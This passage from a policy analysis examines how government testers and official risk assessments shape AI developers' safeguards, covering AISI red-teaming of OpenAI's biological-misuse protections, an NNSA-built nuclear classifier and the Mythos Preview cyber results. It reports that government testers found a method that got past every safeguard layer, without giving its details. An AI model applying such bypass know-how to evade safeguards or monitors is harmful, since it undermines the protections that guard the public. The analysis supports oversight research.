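Government testers have had a more visible effect on safeguards. In May 2025 AISI began trying to bypass OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. In a post that September, OpenAI said it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without the usual refusals, internal guidance on what its models may answer, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. This access, which an ordinary attacker lacks, let AISI find weaknesses faster and identify which layer of protection had failed.

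AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforces its policies, and further training of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous conversations. It doesn't say which reports led to which changes, or how much harder the safeguards are to defeat now.

The effect on the release of GPT-5 was smaller. OpenAI wrote in the system card that one method had got past every layer of protection and that it was still patching the weakness. It published the card on the day it released the model, so this finding evidently didn't delay the release. OpenAI argued that anybody developing such a method in practice would have triggered many alerts and eventually lost their account.

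CAISI also found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI says it fixed within one business day. Anthropic reported in the same month that one weakness the government testers found had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the individual problem. If these were citations, they would count as operative, but the only evidence we have of the changes is the companies' own accounts.

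None of this changed a threshold. OpenAI had already decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as High-capability in biology, and AISI was testing the safeguards that this decision required. Such tests can show that a safeguard is weak, but they happen after the company has decided which risks need safeguards.

The government's role is less clear for GPT-6 Astra. The AISI results in that model's system card may have confirmed OpenAI's view, but OpenAI's stated reasons for its Critical cyber warning and new controls don't depend on those results.

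### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic's nuclear work is the clearest case of a safeguard that a developer could not have built the same way without a government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It has tested Claude models in a secure environment since early 2024. Anthropic left the central judgement to the government, as did OpenAI, which considers the subject impossible to study fully without classified knowledge. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that it did not run its own tests of nuclear and radiological risk.

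In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had developed a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They built it in roughly four steps:

1. NNSA experts tested Claude and drew on their own knowledge of weapons development.
2. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was permitted to share.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote hundreds of artificial conversations to test it.
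4. Anthropic shared the results with NNSA and adjusted the classifier.

Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. If these figures come from the same test, about three quarters of the conversations must have been harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful conversations it missed would account for all the errors, which were about 4% of the total.

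Dangerous conversations are far rarer in real traffic than in this test. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten conversations in a million are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, yet about 99% of its alarms would be false. A test with perhaps 100 harmless conversations can't rule out that false-alarm rate, even if the classifier flags none of them. Anthropic has since run the classifier on actual Claude conversations and said that early results were encouraging, but the 96% figure comes only from the artificial test.

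Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection. If Anthropic had not trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, the model might have done badly in NNSA's tests for that reason alone, and the tests would not show that NNSA had asked the right questions. Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see the questions or the answers.

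Anthropic says the government changed a safeguard in this case, and NNSA has publicly supported the partnership. There is no sign that the government changed a threshold. Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its Responsible Scaling Policy six months after announcing the classifier, so the policy no longer defines the level of nuclear capability that would require such protection. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether NNSA's results ever affected a release.

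### Why this influence is hard to check

Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 card that NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" from its nuclear risk testing, and that Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic therefore can't repeat the test or judge whether it was hard enough, and the public has to rely on Anthropic's summary of the limited information NNSA shares.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A list of the questions that best reveal weapons knowledge would help people seeking that knowledge, and a description of how to bypass a safeguard helps people do so until the company fixes the problem. Even unclassified tests lose their value if developers can train on them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company keeps the DualChem questions private for that reason.

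But secrecy also makes it impossible for readers to tell whether a government test influenced a company's safeguards or was only ceremonial. Suppose an agency tells a company that its model is dangerous, and the company adds a classifier in response. The agency finds nothing wrong with another company's model, but that company adds the same classifier because it had always planned to. Both companies could truthfully write that they had worked with government experts and strengthened their safeguards. To tell the cases apart, a reader would need to know what each company planned before the test and what the agency found.

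Both sides also have reasons to describe the work favourably. The developer gains credibility from government testing, and the tester needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. It helps when the tester publishes its results, because the company then can't choose which ones the public sees. Readers know that Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts only because AISI published the figure. The American center has given up publishing its results. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". Trusting a classified test requires much the same faith, though in both an agency and a developer, because nobody outside can examine it.

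Agencies could publish more details without revealing anything dangerous, such as the date of the test, the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. AISI's post on Mythos Preview contains several of these details and no instructions that an attacker could use.

### Why a test cannot measure the chance of an attack

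Even a fully public test covers only part of the risk. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network when directed to attack it and given access, but did not estimate how many people would try to use the model this way. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

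The risk depends heavily on how many attackers can get the model, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 200 criminal gangs each break into ten company networks a year, and a quarter of those networks are as weakly defended as AISI's. If every gang has the model and it succeeds on 30% of the weak networks, it will take control of 150 networks a year. If only ten gangs can get the model, the number falls to seven or eight. AISI's test would give the same result in both cases because it measures only the model's success rate. When Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, it reduced the risk without changing the model's score.

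Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That could be because OpenAI's safeguards worked, because criminals were slow to adopt the model, because most valuable targets are better defended than a test range, or because some attacks had not yet come to light. The benchmark scores fit all four explanations equally well, though each calls for a different response from a developer.

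A government risk assessment can estimate what a test does not measure. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, has information about who attacks British organisations and how they get in. It could estimate how many networks are as exposed as the one AISI simulated, and how quickly criminals tend to adopt new tools. A developer could combine these estimates with the model's success rate in AISI's test to judge how much harm a wider release might cause. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic bases its cybersecurity argument for restricting the model on what the model can do, and does not estimate how many attackers would use it.

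## Reasons for and against relying on government risk assessments

Few people have argued directly about whether AI developers should base their thresholds and tests on government risk assessments. Most relevant arguments come from work on related subjects, such as how companies choose which dangers to track and how other industries limit risk. Official assessments could give developers a common baseline, make it harder for a company to pick only the threats that suit it, and pass on intelligence that companies can't collect. But the assessments may be too general to base a test on, older than the models, released without their secret details, or based on evidence from the developers themselves.

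### How developers say they choose threats

In its technical report on risk taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum gives four features of a danger that belongs in a safety framework, including a credible path to extreme harm. These features closely match OpenAI's criteria, except that they don't include measurability. Developers look for such dangers through threat modelling, using forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies. The Forum says developers also talk to governments, but its list of methods doesn't include reading official assessments.

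The Forum does cite one such assessment, the UK's National Risk Register, but only in passing. The register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum uses it to show that governments also separate extreme risks from ordinary ones, but takes nothing from it about how likely any danger is.

Developers therefore have to judge for themselves whether a path to harm is credible, and the Forum admits that they have limited evidence for this. Even an honest company could find a threat less credible because addressing it would delay its own products. If there were an official list of dangers, a company would have to explain why it left one out, though the list would not be conclusive, since governments have their own priorities.

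The argument for a common baseline is clearest in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that its six members used slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. But they had not agreed on what "significantly" means or what to compare the model with. OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta with whatever was currently available.

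These differences in baseline can change the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 5% with those of 2023 and 8% with today's. A new model raises this to 10%. That makes success five times as likely as under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, twice as likely as under Anthropic's 2023 baseline, and 25% more likely than under Amazon's baseline of today's tools. All three companies could report honestly on the same model and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

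Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible Scaling* that a government or industry body should eventually standardise risk thresholds, partly because companies might otherwise end up "picking and choosing" their baselines. Their example was a tentative threshold in Anthropic's first policy, which a model would reach when the risk of people misusing AI in some field equalled the risk without AI. One baseline estimate for the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe was about 1 in 100. In a survey of other industries, the highest tolerable chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. A model could therefore have added a yearly risk 100 times the most permissive of those limits before reaching Anthropic's threshold. With a baseline estimate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold would have been ten times stricter.

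Anderson-Samways and colleagues preferred a fixed risk limit to one that moves with the baseline risk. Setting a limit is a political choice, which a risk assessment can only inform. An assessment could provide an agreed estimate of the baseline, but if that estimate were wrong, every company using it would make the same mistake.

### The study that scored twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI measured how closely 12 companies' safety frameworks followed the practices of high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the practice, to 100%. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth,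 governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

| Group | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

For the last column, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median. The other 46 points are for things no company had fully put in writing, such as an acceptable probability of severe harm.

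Covering known risks and justifying any omissions counts for 40% of the risk identification score, looking for unknown risks for 20%, and modelling how each risk could lead to harm for 40%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying omissions. This supports the worry that companies choose convenient threats, because readers of the other nine frameworks can't tell whether a company left out a risk because it was unlikely or because it was inconvenient.

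None of the 65 criteria measures whether a company uses official risk assessments. The closest one in risk identification gives extra credit for citing the literature or taxonomies behind a list of risks, which a company could earn with academic papers alone. Another covers whether companies consult the public or seek guidance from regulators on how much risk to accept. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to high-quality research and information from industry forums, neither of which is guidance from a regulator. A third criterion covers the information companies give to industry peers and government bodies, not their use of government information. NVIDIA, whose framework cites British risk assessments, scored 14% for risk identification, slightly below the median.

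The scores describe what companies had written down, not how well their processes work. Stelling and colleagues did not count system cards, and they assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### What the frameworks leave implicit

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. Unlike organisations that follow these standards, AI developers mostly choose safeguards based directly on what a model can do. They tend not to explain what they mean by risk, why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. They also often don't make clear how they combine several results. For example, if a model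 does very well on a virology exam but novices using it do no better in the laboratory, a reader can't tell from the framework which result counts for more.

The aviation industry has an explicit risk criterion of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can check an aircraft against that limit because they have long records of how often parts fail. AI developers have no comparable records for biological attacks, though government evidence could fill part of the gap.

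Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to justify their thresholds and to refer to existing ones from other fields where available. They found Anthropic among the most explicit about its thresholds because it explained that it loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic borrowed the government's idea of graded precautions, but not an estimate of how dangerous any AI capability is.

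### What governments know that companies don't

An AI company can see how people misuse its own products, but it sees much less of attackers who use a rival's model or no model at all. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Few frameworks include plans to gather this kind of information. In the SaferAI study, ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the company, such as what attackers can now do.

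In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked governments for more help of this kind. It proposed two-way channels for governments and developers to share intelligence about CBRN threats, with legal protection for participating companies. For cybersecurity, it wanted a national AI safety institute to develop tests with the intelligence community and issue guidance to developers as models cross thresholds.

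These proposals are good evidence that at least one leading developer, Anthropic, thinks it lacks information that governments have. They are weaker support for citing published assessments, because Anthropic asked for a continuing exchange of information, much of which would presumably stay secret.

### Turning a cyber finding into a test

The most practical objection is that official assessments are too general to use. Ziosi and colleagues similarly complain that risk management standards are often abstract and not designed for frontier AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) makes no specific policy recommendations, so a developer can't expect to find a ready-made threshold there.

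The National Cyber Security Centre's finding about software flaws is more promising because a developer could try to build a test from it. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* reports that AI will "almost certainly" cut the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which is already down to days.

It would first need a population. The finding concerns "threat actors" in general, who range from teenagers to intelligence services. The developer might choose professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, because a beginner would probably need much longer than a few days. It could give them recently disclosed flaws that the model can't have seen in training, and ask them to write a working exploit for each. Half would use the model with its refusals removed, and half would have the same tools without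 it. (If the model can do the whole job alone, the developer can simply time the model.)

The pass mark is harder to set, because "almost certainly" expresses confidence that the time will fall but not by how much. The developer could base it on how many computers are still exposed when the exploit is ready. Suppose, with invented figures, that owners fix 5% of the affected computers each day and that the testers need four days without the model. By then, 80% are still exposed. If the developer decides that an extra ten percentage points would be unacceptable, the model crosses the threshold when it cuts the time to two days, because 90% are then still exposed.

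| Part of the test | From the official finding | From the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Threat actors in general | Professional penetration testers |
| Task | Exploiting a flaw after its disclosure | Which flaws, tools and test computers to use |
| Comparison | "Days" | A measured time without the model |
| Pass mark | The time will get shorter | Two days, based on the speed of repairs and a limit on extra exposure |

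The pass mark depends heavily on how quickly owners fix their computers. If they fix only 2% a day, 92% are still exposed after four days, so even the fastest model could not add ten percentage points to that share. The developer would have to find out how quickly organisations install fixes, and then decide how much extra exposure is too much.

The finding explains why the developer chose to measure the time to an exploit, so citing it would be operative for the test. The citation would not be operative for the threshold, because the two-day mark comes from somewhere else. Explaining the choice of test is still useful. The companies' own thresholds are hardly more precise, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes in saying that developers must use their judgement about what "significant" help means. The National Cyber Security Centre may also know how quickly British organisations install fixes,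 and it could publish that figure if developers had a use for it.

### Delay, secrecy and circular evidence

Official documents can also be out of date. Ziosi and colleagues raise this problem for standards, which the International Organization for Standardization reviews only every five years. Risk assessments appear more often, but the NCSC's two reports on AI were still 16 months apart. The AI Security Institute has estimated two doubling times for cyber capabilities, under which they would grow fourfold or more than tenfold over that period.

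At that pace, claims about what models can do go out of date quickly. Claims about attackers and their targets should stay accurate longer, because a new model doesn't change how quickly a hospital updates its software or how hard it is to buy a dangerous pathogen. A developer can take these slower-changing facts from an official assessment and measure its own model's capabilities. Governments can also publish more often, as Bengio and colleagues did by issuing updates between their main reports.

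Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. According to ASIS International, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons development, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties. Public assessments may therefore give the least detail about the weapons that matter most.

The best reply is that an agency can publish a conclusion, such as where most would-be attackers fail, without releasing the evidence behind it. Outsiders would have to trust the conclusion, but they could at least check whether the developer had acted on it, which they can't do when the agency briefs the developer privately.

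The last objection is that some official evidence comes from the developers themselves, such as the test results behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding on biological safeguards. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* gives the key phrase, that models might "meaningfully help novices". A threshold based on this phrase would be whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and OpenAI's framework already included both the focus on novices and the "meaningful" standard.

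Independent experts who compare several companies' results can still notice things that no single company would, such as one developer dismissing a danger that its rivals take seriously. Not all official evidence comes from developers. The AI Security Institute ran its own study of novices planning to recover a virus, although it needed the companies' models. Evidence about how quickly attackers exploit new flaws depends even less on what AI companies report, because the organisations under attack can observe this themselves.
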